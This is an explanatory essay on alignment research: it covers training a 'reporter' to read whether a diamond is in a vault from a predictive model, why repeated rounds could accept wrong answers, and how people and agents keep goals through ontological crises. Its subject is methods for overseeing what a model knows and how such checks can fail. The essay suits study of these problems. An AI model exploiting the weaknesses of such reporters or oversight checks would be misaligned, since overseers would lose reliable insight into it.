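Developers might try to find a concept inside a learned model by giving examples. Suppose a model predicts what the cameras in a vault will show, and people answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" in easy cases. A second program, called a reporter, learns to read the answer from the model's internal calculations. Developers hope the reporter will also be right in cases that people can't judge.

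Some AI safety researchers doubt that any automatic method could guarantee this. They require that the reporter never answer yes when the truth is no, and that it answer yes in at least one case outside the easy ones. If a method always met both requirements, developers could repeat it:

1. Find a reporter using the easy cases.
2. Add the new cases in which it answers yes, since those answers must be right.
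3. Train another model and find a reporter that goes beyond the enlarged set.
4. Continue until no cases remain.

The researchers doubt that a finite list of answers about ordinary vaults would lead to correct answers about every situation, however strange. In strange situations people adjust their concepts according to what they value, and the original answers contained nothing about values.

One example is a surgical robot that turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, molecule by molecule. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because it couldn't digest ordinary food. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original, and rotating either the dog or the diamond would be harmless, so the reporter would have to account for which changes matter for which things. A good model could predict that the dog would starve, so the example is partly about facts. But someone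 who had only thought to ask "Is the dog healthy?" might be told yes.

The researchers acknowledge that they have no formal proof of impossibility, and critics have made some good replies, including that the argument shifts from cases where the question has a definite answer to cases where the question itself is unclear. It is less surprising that the method could answer every question if the unclear cases are left out, but if they are included, there is little reason to expect that developers could always find a suitable model for step 3.

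Another reply is that the reporter could answer "ambiguous", and a planner could then choose plans that clearly keep the diamond safe. The process might also stop by itself at a limited set of cases that follow from the examples. The researchers answer that a reporter would need to understand people's values to know where to stop.

The critics are right that the argument doesn't rule out such a method, but the guarantee it assumes is very hard to meet. If each round had even a 1 percent chance of accepting a wrong yes, the chance of accepting at least one wrong yes in 100 rounds would be about 63 percent, and each wrong answer would become an example for the next round. Also, every ordinary healthy dog can digest its food, so you can't tell from a list of ordinary dogs whether "healthy" means having sound organs or being able to live.

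### How people keep their goals

People seem to keep their goals when their concepts change, without needing an algorithm to do it. A robot that collects spare change might have a model of coins, sofas and people. If someone replaced that model with particle physics, the robot's goal would be undefined and it would stop, whereas a person who studies particle physics goes on picking up coins.

One explanation is that people never replace the old model, so they never translate their goals into a new one. They keep thinking in terms of themselves, other people and ordinary objects, and use physics only for particular problems. A doctor can learn how nerves carry signals without deciding which movements of particles are pain.

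Arbital suggests that people who try to look at life through physics can run into trouble. People care about others partly through empathy, which responds to a person and not to a description of atoms, so someone who hears that only atoms are real may conclude that nothing matters. Loss of faith, the human example in LessWrong's *Ontological crisis*, may be a milder change. A former believer's world still contains the same people and objects, just without God. Losing faith would be a severe crisis for someone whose every duty came from God, but most believers probably have other reasons for what they do.

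An agent might be able to keep its goals the way people do. The world affects a person's senses, the brain forms a picture, and the person judges the picture. These steps connect the physical world to a judgement, even if the person knows no physics. An agent could keep this chain as its goal and work out how the farmer would judge each possible pond. But the chain was never meant to handle every possible state of the world, and a farmer who looked at a good enough poster of carp would judge the pond full even if it had none.

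If people had a reliable method, they should also reach similar conclusions. When they learn that the brain is a physical system, some deny that this applies to choice, some redefine free will to fit, and others conclude that free will doesn't exist. People also still disagree about how much animals matter. Familiar examples may make people look better at this than they are. *Ontological Crises* (2018) observes that writers usually choose cases where it is fairly obvious how people would want the crisis resolved.

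Temperature is one of those cases, and physicists did have a method for it because they knew what they used temperature for. In other cases, the evidence mostly suggests that people tolerate vague concepts, and can do so because they rarely pursue a goal to its extreme.

People can tolerate a vague concept only as long as nobody has much to gain from the vagueness. "One person, one vote" works without an exact definition of a person because no one can be copied. If people could run as software, someone could make a million copies before an election, and officials would have to decide whether the copies counted as one voter or a million.
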